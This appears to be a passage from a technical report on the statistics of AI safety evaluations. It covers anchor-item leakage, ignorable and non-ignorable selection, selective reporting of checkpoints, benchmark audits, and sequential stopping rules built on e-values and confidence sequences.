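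Epoch AI fits all the data together, so a new result for one model can slightly change the scores of others that nobody has retested. This uses the evidence better than freezing the old values, but it means scores from different editions aren't strictly comparable. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* put GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. When gaps are this small, anyone tracking progress should take all the scores from one edition and record its date.

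Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because few models do well on them at first. A model that later scores well would then seem more capable than it is until more results bring the difficulty estimate down.

The method also treats capability as a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. For safety testing, this limitation matters more than a point or two on the index. A checkpoint could become much better at cyberattacks while its general score hardly changed, so evaluators need a separate scale for each dangerous capability.

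### When anchor items fail

Anchors work only if their difficulty relative to the other tasks is the same for every checkpoint. If an anchor leaks into the training data, later checkpoints may have learned its answer, which makes it easier for them than for earlier checkpoints.

In ordinary exams, a few altered items do little damage. *Item Recalibration and Stability* calculates that if 2% or 3% of the items in a bank become 1 logit easier or harder, the average candidate's estimate moves by 0.02 or 0.03 logits, well below the standard error of about 0.2 on a 100-item test. But a link may rest on far fewer items. Suppose 5 of 20 anchors leak and each becomes 2 logits easier for B. On average, the anchors then overstate B's capability by 0.5 logits, nearly as much as B's lead in the earlier example. The new tasks also look about 0.5 logits harder than they are, because B fails more of them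 than its overstated capability would predict.

Evaluators can detect a leak like this by comparing results across the anchors. If B's lead over A is much larger on five anchors than on the other fifteen, they should investigate those five. They should decide beforehand how large a discrepancy justifies dropping an anchor, and apply that rule whether the discrepancy favors A or B.

If every anchor has leaked, their results will still be consistent, so comparing anchors with each other won't reveal the leak. The evaluators then need to run both checkpoints on tasks written since the newer one was trained. If the newer checkpoint leads by 1.5 logits on the anchors but only 0.5 on the fresh tasks, that would be a clear warning that leakage has inflated its anchor score.

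A similar check is possible for FrontierMath because Epoch AI records who has seen which problems. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 hardest problems then in use. GPT-5 Pro solved 8 of the 48, including 5 of the 20 that Epoch had held back. It solved 25% of the problems held back and 11% of the others. A leak would produce the opposite pattern, but eight solutions are too few to rule one out.

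A difference between scores on public and private tasks doesn't prove a leak either. Without the public tasks in METR's suite, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon falls by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the fall comes from a handful of public tasks on AI research. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and the model also does well on similar tasks elsewhere. METR suspects that the fall mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the original suite had a related weakness, because it had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours and their topics were public. A developer could therefore improve its models' results by training on similar material, even unintentionally.

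Anchors also stop being useful when they become too easy. If a checkpoint passes 40 of 100 anchors, its score has a standard error of 0.20 logits, but if it passes 98, the standard error is about 0.7. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described METR's new suite as nearly saturated a month after its release. Evaluators should therefore add harder anchors while the current checkpoints still fail some of the old ones.

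Even a secret item of suitable difficulty can give scores that aren't comparable over time if the conditions around it change. In 1986 the main US survey of school achievement, the NAEP, appeared to show a steep fall in reading ability since 1984. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes a substantial decrease among 9- and 17-year-olds but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. Zwick (1992) attributes part of the apparent fall to changes in the order and context of the questions. According to Education Week (1990), a later analysis found only a slight decline. It included the advice "When measuring change, do not change the measure" and a recommendation that new items count towards long-term trends only after appearing in two consecutive assessments.

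For a language model, the context includes the system prompt, the available tools and anything earlier in the conversation. An anchor with the same wording may be much easier under a new harness. Evaluators should therefore run the anchors under the old conditions as well as the new ones, at least for a few checkpoints. If they have no anchors they trust and can't rerun the old checkpoints, they should start a new series of scores and judge the next checkpoint on its new results alone.

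## When earlier results decide what is tested or reported

Evaluators usually look at the results of one test before choosing the next. They test more where a checkpoint failed, drop tests that every checkpoint passes, recheck scores that look wrong, and publish only some results. These habits all leave gaps in the data, and whether the gaps distort the posterior depends on why the data are missing.

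### When an analyst can ignore the selection

*Inference and missing data* (Rubin, 1976) gives two conditions under which a Bayesian can ignore the process that caused data to be missing. First, the data must be "missing at random", meaning that, given the results in the analysis, the probability of these particular gaps is the same whatever the missing values are. Second, learning about any unknowns that govern that process must reveal nothing about θ.

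Let y be the results in the analysis and z the missing ones. The probability of the record is a sum over everything z could have been:

Σ P(y, z | θ) × P(selection | y, z).

If the second factor is the same for every z, it comes outside the sum, which leaves

P(selection | y) × P(y | θ).

Only P(y | θ) depends on θ, so the selection cancels out of the posterior. Statisticians call such a selection ignorable. Seaman, Galati and colleagues prove this result for Bayesian analysis in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (2013). In their proof, the second condition means that θ and the selection's unknowns are independent under the prior.

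Stopping-rule invariance is a special case. If evaluators could have run 200 prompts but stopped after 58, the other 142 responses are missing. The decision to stop depended only on the 58 recorded responses, so P(selection | y) is the factor c that cancelled earlier. The manager who stopped a test after reading reports of misbehaviour violated the first condition, because her decision depended on information related to θ that the analysis left out.

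Seaman and colleagues point out that statisticians have used "missing at random" in two senses. For a posterior, the condition has to hold only for the observed record. Suppose a manager would consult confidential reports only if a test produced more than five harmful responses, and this one produced two. Her policy doesn't affect the posterior for this test. But anyone studying how the procedure performs over many tests has to include the cases in which she would have consulted the reports.

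Even when selection is ignorable, a bad prior can still distort the results. Decades before De Heide and Grünwald's simulations, Rosenbaum and Rubin (1984) warned in *Sensitivity of Bayes Inference with Data-Dependent Stopping Rules* that such a prior is likely to do more harm when the decision to stop depends on the data.

### Adding tests where a checkpoint failed

Suppose a pool of prompts has ten categories that are equally common in real use. Evaluators run 20 prompts from each and get 4 harmful responses, all in one category. They then draw another 200 prompts from that category, and 28 of the responses are harmful.

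The raw rate of harmful responses is 32 out of 400, or 8%, which is above the 5% limit only because 220 of the prompts now come from a category that makes up a tenth of real use. The rate in that category is 32/220, or about 14.5%, and the other nine categories produced no harmful responses in 180 prompts. Weighting the ten categories equally gives an overall rate of about 1.5%.

The evaluators chose the extra prompts based on results they had recorded, so the selection is ignorable if the analysis includes those results, the category of each prompt and each category's share of real use. An analysis that uses a single θ for all 400 responses leaves out the categories and gives the wrong answer. The rate within a category can also matter, as well as the overall rate. A developer might reasonably refuse to release a model that gives harmful responses to one in seven prompts on a topic such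 as self-harm.

The adaptive method in *Knowing When to Stop* also bases its choices on recorded responses, so the analysis doesn't need to model how those choices were made, as long as the method's hierarchical model describes the items correctly.

When red-teamers find a failure, they often write variants of the prompt that caused it. These variants aren't a random sample of the category, so they show how easily the failure recurs on similar prompts but not how common it is across the category. They need their own term in the statistical model, as do new items in a revised suite.

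### Dropping tests that every checkpoint passes

A team may drop a test suite after 21 checkpoints in a row pass it. The decision depends on recorded results, so it is ignorable if those results stay in the analysis. However, the team will have no direct evidence of how the next checkpoint behaves on that suite. The posterior for that behaviour comes entirely from the earlier checkpoints and the prior for how far behaviour can drift.

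That evidence wears out faster than one might expect. Under the uniform prior on the chance of a jump, 20 intervals without one left a probability of 4.5% for the next interval. The probability of at least one jump in the next ten intervals is

1 − 21/31 = 32%.

If the team trains ten more checkpoints without running the suite again, it has roughly a one in three chance of missing a jump. Running the suite at every fifth checkpoint, or a random tenth of its prompts at every checkpoint, would take little compute and still give the team some direct evidence.

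Removing easy suites also lowers any average over all the suites, so the team has to link the old and new versions before comparing scores.

### Auditing only the surprising results

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems taken from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model proposes a change to the code without seeing the tests used to grade it, and it solves the problem only if every test passes. By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models' limitations or by flaws in the benchmark.

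OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name the problem didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

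The 59.4% figure is the share of flawed problems among the 138 that OpenAI audited, not among all 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full set, and that is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. If one in ten of those is flawed, the total is 24%, and if all of them are, it is 89%.

The choice of problems depended on o3's recorded results. If the analysis includes those results, the selection is ignorable, which means that an analyst can analyse the data she has without modelling the selection. But she has no data on the 362 problems that o3 solved, because nobody examined them. If she lets the flaw rate differ between problems that o3 solved and problems that it didn't, her posterior for the solved group is just her prior.

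Checking a random sample of the 362 would have helped a great deal. If reviewers had checked 60 and found no flaws, then under a uniform prior there would be a 95% probability that fewer than 5% of the 362 were flawed, which would put the flawed share of the whole benchmark at about 20% at most.

The audited and unaudited problems probably have different flaws as well. An audit of failures is good at finding tests that reject correct solutions, because those tests cause failures. It is more likely to miss tests that accept incomplete solutions, because they make a problem look solved. A model may also solve a flawed problem because it has already learned the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and OpenAI found signs that the model had learned some of the answers from its training data.

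OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement, was broader. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of the flagged tasks to be broken, while a separate group of software engineers judged 249 to be broken. These counts are 70% and 87% of the flagged tasks, but 27% and 34% of all the public tasks. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the benchmark is broken assumes that the filter missed few broken tasks. The engineers thought the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks was tests that checked too little, a flaw that an audit of failures tends to miss. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

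Checks on automated auditing tools have the same limitation if they cover only what the tool flagged. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), reviewers examined 56 of the major issues an AI auditor had reported in 12 benchmarks and fully confirmed 73%. This figure helps measure false alarms but does not measure how many flaws the auditor missed. Missed flaws matter because removing flagged items changed model rankings on public leaderboards.

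Safety evaluators can make this mistake with their graders. Suppose a grader marks 8 of 200 responses as harmful, too many to pass under the running example's rule. The team rechecks only those 8 and finds that 4 were harmless. The count drops to 4, and the checkpoint passes. But if the grader also missed the harm in 2% of the other 192 responses, the true number is still about 8.

The team should also recheck a random sample of the unflagged responses, because rechecking only the results it dislikes will correct errors in only one direction. If it rechecks 48 of the 192 unflagged responses, each harmful response it finds counts as four in the estimated total. The analysis has to include the grader's original verdicts, which responses the team rechecked, and how it chose them.

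### Reporting only the best checkpoint

In the practices described so far, the evaluators still have the results that guided their choices, but an outside reader often doesn't. Suppose ten checkpoints all have the same true rate of harmful responses, and evaluators test each one on a separate random set of 50 prompts. The best-scoring checkpoint gives no harmful responses, and the developer publishes only that result.

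A reader who takes it for the developer's only test will compare the chances of 50 harmless responses in a row. If she wants to know whether the rate is 1% or 5%, the ratio is

0.99⁵⁰ ÷ 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.605 ÷ 0.077 = 7.9.

The result seems to favour the lower rate by 7.9 to 1. But what the developer published is the best of ten results, and it would have published the same thing if any of the ten checkpoints had given no harmful responses. The right ratio is

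[1 − (1 − 0.605)¹⁰] ÷ [1 − (1 − 0.077)¹⁰] = 0.9999 ÷ 0.551 = 1.8.

If the rate is 5%, there is a 55% chance that at least one of the ten checkpoints gets a perfect score, so seeing a perfect score among them is weak evidence that the rate is lower. The table shows how the strength of this evidence depends on the number of checkpoints.

| Checkpoints tested | Odds in favour of 1% over 5% | Probability that the rate is 5%, starting from even odds |
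|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 to 1 | 11% |
| 5 | 3.0 to 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 1.8 to 1 | 36% |
| 20 | 1.3 to 1 | 44% |

The selection isn't ignorable because the developer chose what to publish by looking at nine results that the reader can't see. This is consistent with Dawid's argument that a Bayesian needs no adjustment for selection. His reason, as quoted by Senn (2008), is that the posterior is "already fully conditioned on the data", but the reader's posterior isn't conditioned on those nine results.

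If the developer had published all ten results, no correction would be needed and readers would learn far more. Five harmful responses among the 500 would favour a rate of 1% over 5% by about 235,000 to 1, while twenty-five would favour 5% over 1% by more than 900 million to 1.

The example assumes that the ten results are independent. If the evaluators give every checkpoint the same prompts, the results are positively correlated, and the best of the ten overstates safety by less.

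### Reporting only the final checkpoint

Publishing only the final checkpoint's result doesn't bias the reader if the training schedule determined which checkpoint would be last. The reader can then accept the 7.9 to 1 as reported, though the earlier results would still be useful evidence.

Now suppose the developer keeps testing new checkpoints until one gives 50 harmless responses, and then publishes only that result. If the true rate of harmful responses never changes, a checkpoint will eventually pass whether that rate is 1% or 5%. The published result is certain in both cases, so it is not evidence for one rate over the other.

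If the developer also reports that three earlier checkpoints failed, the reader can calculate the chance of three failures followed by a pass. That chance is 3.7% at a rate of 1% and 6.1% at a rate of 5%. The evidence now favours the higher rate by 1.6 to 1, although the final checkpoint's score hasn't changed.

Zero harmful responses out of 50 can therefore provide evidence of 7.9 to 1, 1.8 to 1 or none at all, depending on what led the developer to publish that result. At a minimum, the reader needs to know how many checkpoints were tested and the rule for choosing which result to publish. If training changes the rate of harmful responses, as it usually does, the reader also needs each checkpoint's results and a prior for how much the rate drifts between checkpoints.

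### Correcting for results that nobody published

Readers of a public leaderboard can at least see the scores of the models that lost. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) use those models' task-by-task results to estimate how much luck inflates the winner's score. They repeatedly draw random samples of the tasks, rank all the models on each sample, and measure how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full set. For 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, they estimate that the top score of 79.2%, shared by two models, is about 0.9 percentage points too high. The record on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

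This method can't correct for models that a company tested privately and never submitted. According to earlier research cited in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026), Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public comparison platform before one release and released the best. Yang and Chen ask how many hidden variants a company could have tested before luck could explain its published lead. The number depends on how similar the variants are, because testing ten near-copies inflates the best score less than testing ten unrelated models. In their examples, 27 related variants inflate the best score about as much as 5 to 19 independent ones.

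Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard was better than the next-ranked model. Only three were statistically significant, even before allowing for hidden variants. The top model's lead was 2.6 standard errors, and in their main scenarios it would remain significant after allowing for 13 to 17 hidden variants but not 27.

A reader of a safety report could ask the same question. In the example of ten checkpoints, the evidence for the lower rate is at least 3 to 1 only if the developer tested no more than five. But Yang and Chen's method assumes that the developer fixed its set of variants before seeing any benchmark results, so it doesn't cover the many checkpoints that developers create in response to such results.

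Some statistical methods try to estimate the selection from the published results. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applied one to tables from Papers with Code, a site that collected published benchmark scores. The method jointly models the scores and whether researchers reported them. In 8 of 13 attempts, it estimated a correlation of exactly 1 or −1 between the two, a well-known sign that the data can't separate them. The other estimates differed on the direction of the bias. The method needs something that affects whether a result appears but not the result itself, such as a conference's page limit. Without that, the correction depends mostly on the model's assumptions.

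### Archives that keep only the final results

Missing history also makes it hard to tell when performance changed. *Bayesian Frontier-Evaluation Testing Under Repeated Top-k Reporting* (Long) studies public records that show only the leading k systems at any time, as many leaderboards do. Repeated snapshots of the list can narrow down how the best performance changed over time, but the last list alone may not, because different histories can end in the same list.

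*Bayesian Inference and Decision Audits for Public Archives of Frontier AI Evaluations* (Long, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 systems in which two different histories produce the same final record. The best system comes within 0.05 of the maximum possible score at time 23 in one history and at time 75 in the other. Collecting more final results of the same kind wouldn't reveal which history occurred.

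Two training runs might both end with a checkpoint that completes 60% of a set of dangerous tasks. If one run reached that level months before the end, employees may have been using a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, but the final scores would be identical.

Long's evidence that repeated snapshots solve the problem is much weaker. In simulations, a model that used them made the right yes-or-no decision in 219 of 225 cases, but a model that used only the final record did equally well on that decision in a matched comparison. The intervals for when progress levelled off also often missed the true time. The model in the related paper failed its own checks, including one on simulated data. The argument about final-only archives doesn't depend on any of these models, because a single pair of histories is enough to prove it.

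### The record an outside reader needs

*MetaLead* (2026) reports that earlier leaderboard datasets contained only the best results. Its own format also includes failed variations and negative results. Readers of a safety evaluation need all of these results, and they also need to know when the developer looked at them and what it could have done in response. The table lists what a full record should contain and compares it with some of the evaluation reports already described.

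| Entry, with dates | What readers can't judge without it | What developers and evaluators have published |
|---|---|---|
| Every look and its result | Whether the final test was the first attempt or the tenth | An Anthropic researcher described the stopping rule for Claude Opus 4 in general terms, in a reply to a critic |
| Every checkpoint tested | How many candidates the published one beat, and whether the evidence comes from the released model | Readers know that Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and not the released version |
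| Every suite version | Whether two scores measure the same thing | METR numbers its versions and links to its data, and Epoch AI lists corrected and removed problems |
| Every exclusion and the reason | Whether someone left out results because they were bad | Anthropic explained why it withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5, and METR published GPT-5.6 Sol's results under three treatments of cheating |
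| The prior, including expected drift | How much of the conclusion comes from the new data | OpenAI and Anthropic describe holistic or partly subjective judgements, not calculations from a stated prior |
| The decision rule | Whether the developer moved the threshold after seeing the score | OpenAI sets indicative thresholds beforehand, but its advisory group can decide when to ask for more tests |

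These examples report suite versions and exclusions much better than interim looks, priors and decision rules. This may be partly because a benchmark's maintainers can publish their changes without embarrassing anyone, while a list of failed checkpoints shows how often a model misbehaved before release.

The dates show which decisions came before the results. A developer that excludes a faulty grader before seeing the scores can't have based that choice on them. If it excludes the grader afterwards, readers should ask for the results with and without it.

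Developers can publish most of this record without revealing any test prompts. For each test they could list the date, checkpoint, suite version, number of prompts and number of harmful responses, and identify the prompts only by a code. An outside evaluator with access to the prompts could check that they match the codes.

Someone other than the developer should also keep a copy. Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask companies how many candidates they tested and how they fixed the set beforehand, but warn that a declared number isn't proof. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that audits work only if the underlying evaluations are rigorous and feed into decisions. OpenAI has agreed to give outside organisations access to checkpoints and evaluation data. These organisations could check both conditions if they received each result when OpenAI did, rather than a selection at the end.

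## Stopping rules with guaranteed error rates

With a full record, an outside reader can repeat the analysis using her own prior. If she doesn't trust any prior, she may instead want a guarantee that the developer's procedure rarely clears a checkpoint that is over the limit, however often the evaluators look. Evaluators can provide this guarantee by planning their looks in advance, by tightening a Bayesian threshold until simulations show few enough errors, or by using a measure of evidence that stays valid at every look.

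### Planned looks

Medical statisticians developed the first of these methods in the 1970s. In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using the same boundary at every look, set stricter than for a single test. His boundary is 2.18 standard errors for two looks, the figure in Berger and Wolpert's story of the scientist and her grant, and 2.41 for five. Two years later Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts high and falls with each look. With five looks, a trial needs 4.56 standard errors to stop at the first look but only 2.04 at the last, close to the 1.96 for a single test. Pocock's boundary makes early stopping easier, while O'Brien and Fleming's suits a team that expects to run most of the test and wants the final look to be nearly as powerful as a single test.

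Both methods require the team to fix the number of looks in advance and space them equally. Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed both requirements in 1983 with error spending. The team decides beforehand how much of its allowed error rate it may have used by each stage of the test, and at each look it sets the boundary so that the error used so far stays within that amount.

Suppose the team in the running example has a 5% budget for false clearance and releases it evenly over 200 prompts, so that it can use up to 2.5% by prompt 100. A checkpoint whose true harmful-response rate is exactly at the limit would produce at most one harmful response in 100 prompts about 3.7% of the time. That exceeds 2.5%, so the team clears the checkpoint at this look only if there are no harmful responses, which uses 0.6%. At 200 prompts, it can clear the checkpoint with up to 4 harmful responses, for a total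 false-clearance chance of 3.0%. If the schedule changes and the team adds a look at 150 prompts, it can allow up to 2 harmful responses there, and the total over all three looks rises to 3.6%.

The calculation assumes that the timing of the looks doesn't depend on the results, so the team may not add a look in response to results that seem promising. Error spending therefore suits a programme with a few scheduled reviews of each checkpoint, but not a dashboard that staff can check at any time.

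### Tightening a Bayesian threshold

A Bayesian team can control its error rate without changing how it calculates the posterior. It clears a checkpoint only if the posterior probability that the checkpoint exceeds the limit is below a threshold, and it sets that threshold by simulation. The team simulates many tests of a checkpoint exactly at the limit, applies its planned looks to each, and counts how many end in clearance. If too many do, it lowers the threshold and repeats the simulation. With 10,000 simulated tests, an estimated error rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

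The error rates in the running example can be calculated exactly. With a uniform prior, a look after every response and at most 200 prompts, clearing whenever the posterior probability fell below 5% gave a 12.2% chance of falsely clearing a checkpoint whose harmful response rate was at the limit. Lowering the threshold to 2% reduces this chance to 4.7%. The team then needs 76 responses instead of 58 to clear a checkpoint if none are harmful, 114 if one is harmful and 147 if two are.

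This method can handle complicated designs with many suites and a hierarchical model, for which nobody has worked out boundaries. Its guarantee covers only the conditions that the team simulated. If each scenario appears in ten versions and the team simulates them as unrelated prompts, the real error rate will be higher than the simulated one. The guarantee also ends at 200 prompts. A team that kept testing beyond that with the 2% threshold would eventually clear a checkpoint at the limit, just as it would with a 5% threshold.

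### Betting against the limit

An e-value avoids the need for a maximum. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each response. She wants to discredit the claim that the checkpoint's rate of harmful responses is 5% or more, so she bets as if it were 1%. Each harmless response multiplies her money by 0.99/0.95, or 1.042, and each harmful one multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. After any number of responses her money is

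E = (0.99/0.95)ʰᵃʳᵐˡᵉˢˢ × 0.2ʰᵃʳᵐᶠᵘˡ,

where the exponents are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses.

If the true rate is 5%, her average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is 8%, the average multiplier is 0.975, so she loses on average. The game doesn't favour her at any rate of 5% or more, so a large E is evidence against all of those rates. Statisticians call a running measure of evidence like this an e-process, and its value whenever the evaluators stop is an e-value.

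Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often such a gambler can get rich by luck. If the claim she is betting against is true, then

P(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

The reasoning is the same as for a Bayes factor against a single value. Money that never goes below zero and averages at most $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20.

The evaluators can therefore clear the checkpoint if E reaches 20, however often they look and however long they test. The 5% bound on false clearance holds for a harmful response rate of exactly 5%, as stated earlier, and for every higher rate. Reaching 20 still takes 73 harmless responses in a row. Each harmful response divides E by 5, and it takes about 39 more harmless ones to make up the loss.

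Under the uniform prior, 58 harmless responses were enough. A guarantee that holds without any prior requires 15 more. The table compares the procedures for a checkpoint with a true rate of 1%, stopping at 200 prompts in every case.

| Procedure | Harmful responses allowed | False clearance at the 5% limit | Chance that a 1% checkpoint passes | Average prompts for a 1% checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
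| One look | 4 at 200 prompts | 2.6% | 95% | 200 |
| Two looks with error spending | 0 at 100, 4 at 200 | 3.0% | 95% | 163 |
| Posterior below 2%, look after every response | 0 at 76, 1 at 114, 2 at 147, 3 at 178 | 4.7% | 92% | 113 |
| Evidence of 20, look after every response | 0 at 73, 1 at 113, 2 at 153, 3 at 193 | 4.5% | 90% | 112 |

The last two procedures are almost the same over 200 prompts, but only the e-value lets the team go on to test the remaining checkpoints without exceeding a 5% chance of error.

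The gambler has to choose her bet before she sees the response. If she bets on a rate of 0%, she needs only 59 harmless responses, but one harmful response leaves her with nothing. If she bets on 1% and the true rate is 3%, her evidence tends to shrink even though the checkpoint is acceptable. She can hedge by dividing her stake among several rates, but spreading it evenly from 0 to 5% raises the requirement to 88 harmless responses in a row.

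Even when a stopping rule has a low error rate, many of the checkpoints it clears can be bad. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) applies e-processes to programs that generate an answer and check it before releasing it. It distinguishes the chance of releasing something when no correct answer is available from the share of released answers that are wrong. Its theory mainly controls the first, although users care most about the second. In the earlier example, where 90% of a developer's checkpoints were just over the limit and the rest had a rate of 1%, about 31% of the checkpoints cleared by the e-value rule within 200 prompts would be over the limit, compared with 20% for a single test.

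### When a Bayes factor is an e-value

The gambler's money is the Bayes factor for a rate of 1% against 5%. A Bayes factor against a single value is an e-value if its prior is proper and the evaluators chose that prior beforehand. When the null hypothesis covers a range of rates, the Bayes factor must average at most 1 under every rate in the range. The Bayes factor for 1% against 5% meets this condition, and so does the hedged version, because both use the boundary rate of 5% in the denominator.

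The obvious Bayes factor for the running example fails it. Suppose an evaluator spreads one prior evenly over rates below 5% and another evenly over rates above 5%, and compares the two. The second prior puts most of its weight on rates like 30% or 80%, which a few harmless responses rule out. After only 14 harmless responses in a row, the Bayes factor in favour of an acceptable rate passes 20. A checkpoint at the limit gives 14 in a row 49% of the time, so clearing it at a Bayes factor of 20 would be reckless. (A Bayesian with the uniform prior wouldn't do so, since she starts with odds of 19 to 1 against an acceptable rate.)

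### Confidence sequences

Evaluators often want a range for θ as well as a decision. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) point out in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an ordinary 95% confidence interval keeps its guarantee only at a sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every response, and with 95% probability all the intervals contain θ.

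To build a confidence sequence, the evaluators run a separate bet against every possible rate and keep the rates against which the evidence is still below 20. By Ville's inequality, the bet against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so there is at least a 95% chance that they never drop the true rate. If they spread each bet evenly over all rates from 0 to 100%, then 4 harmful responses out of 200 give an interval from 0.15% to 7.9%. An ordinary 95% interval for the same data runs from about 0.5% to 5.0%. With 20 harmful responses out of 1,000, the confidence sequence narrows to between 0.7% and 4.2%.

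Hsu and Shekhar tried to narrow the intervals faster by using older models' results to choose which questions to ask a new model. In some of their tests, choosing questions at random worked better than the more elaborate rules. When a rule rarely selects a question, the answer to that question gets a large weight, so the bets have to stay small to avoid bankruptcy.

### A budget for 20 checkpoints

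Ville's inequality limits the error for one checkpoint. If a developer tests 20 checkpoints and clears each once its evidence reaches 20, the chance of at least one false clearance can be far above 5%. To keep the total chance within 5%, the developer can divide the allowed error equally, which gives each checkpoint 0.25% and raises the required evidence to 400. Reaching 400 takes 146 harmless responses in a row, plus about 39 more for each harmful response. A checkpoint with a true harmful-response rate of 1% needs about 240 responses on average, twice as many as it needs to reach 20.

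A developer that doesn't know how many checkpoints it will test can give the kth checkpoint 1/[k(k + 1)] of the 5% error budget. The first checkpoint gets half the budget, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the total never exceeds 5%. The first checkpoint then needs 90 harmless responses in a row, and the twentieth needs 220.

The evidence starts again at 1 for each checkpoint. If the evaluators carried over evidence of 10 from the first checkpoint and the second doubled it, the resulting 20 would be evidence against the claim that both checkpoints are over the limit, but the second could still be over it. The evaluators also can't restart a checkpoint's test after a bad beginning unless they give the new attempt its own share of the budget.

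The developer can use earlier results to decide how to train the next checkpoint, provided that the evaluators draw new prompts for it. Training has finished when the test begins, so the checkpoint has a fixed rate θ, and each new random prompt produces a harmful response with probability θ regardless of earlier results. If θ is 5% or more, every bet is still fair or unfavourable, so the chance of a false clearance is at most 0.25%. This bound holds for every possible history, so the chance of at least one false clearance in 20 such tests is at most 5%. The evaluators don't need a prior for how far a checkpoint may have drifted.

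Reusing prompts invalidates the error guarantee. Suppose training on the old prompts has cut harmful responses to 1% on those prompts, while the rate on new ones is still 8%. On the old prompts, the average multiplier is 1.034, so the evidence for passing the checkpoint grows when it should shrink. With enough old prompts, it will probably reach the boundary of 400 after about 240 responses. Repeated looks don't cause this error, and a stricter boundary only delays it.

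A faulty grader causes a similar problem on new prompts. If it misses enough harm to make a true rate of 5% look like 4%, the average multiplier is 1.008. Because that is above 1, Ville's inequality no longer applies, and the evaluators would have to bet against 4% instead of 5%.

### Controlling the share of false clearances

Dividing the budget limits the chance of even one false clearance. Online false discovery rate control is more lenient, limiting the expected share of clearances that are false in a series of tests that arrive one at a time. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, suggest the e-LOND method for developers that test many successive updates.

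Under e-LOND, each clearance makes the next one easier. With 20 checkpoints and equal shares, the first clearance requires evidence of 400. After one clearance, the requirement falls to 200, or 129 harmless responses in a row, and after nine it falls to 40, or 90 in a row. If the first 19 checkpoints clear, the twentieth needs 20.

The method suits alarms that only prompt a closer look, but it is a poor way to clear checkpoints for release because a run of harmless early checkpoints would relax the standard just as the model was becoming more capable.

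### Ranking models while the results arrive

Several papers from 2026 apply e-values to AI evaluation. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) study leaderboards that people check while the evaluation is still running. They simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and checked the rankings 200 times. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly ranked at least one model above another in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test. With a single planned check, the same methods made errors in under 4% of runs. Khosravi and Huo's method made errors in 1.6% of runs with all 200 checks.

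For each pair of models, the method runs a bet that one will outscore the other. It starts with every possible ordering of the models, including ties, and discards an ordering once the average evidence against the comparisons it implies reaches 20. It reports only what holds in all the remaining orderings. This corrects for both the number of models and the number of times the results are checked, and it works even though all the models answer the same questions.

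Early stopping can greatly reduce the testing needed. Using results from 395 models, Khosravi and Huo could establish whether each model was in the top three on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 6.2% of the full evaluation. Models with similar scores took longer to separate. Halfway through ARC-Challenge, a science test, the method had separated almost none of the top twenty models.

The evaluators must fix the set of models in advance, so the method can't cover checkpoints that a developer hasn't trained yet. They also can't choose questions in response to the results. A correct ranking on the benchmark may not carry over to other tasks, or may reflect answers that a model learned in training.

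A model can also score differently each time it takes the same test. In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ranked ten models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and found that the ranking from a single run differed from the ranking over 20 runs in 9 of 20 cases. Their method controls the chance of a false comparison across repeated runs, and it settled 41 of the 45 pairs of models after two runs. It covers only the questions in the benchmark and needs independent runs. Gao and colleagues warn that different random seeds don't ensure independence if the runs share a cache.

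### Deciding whether an update made things worse

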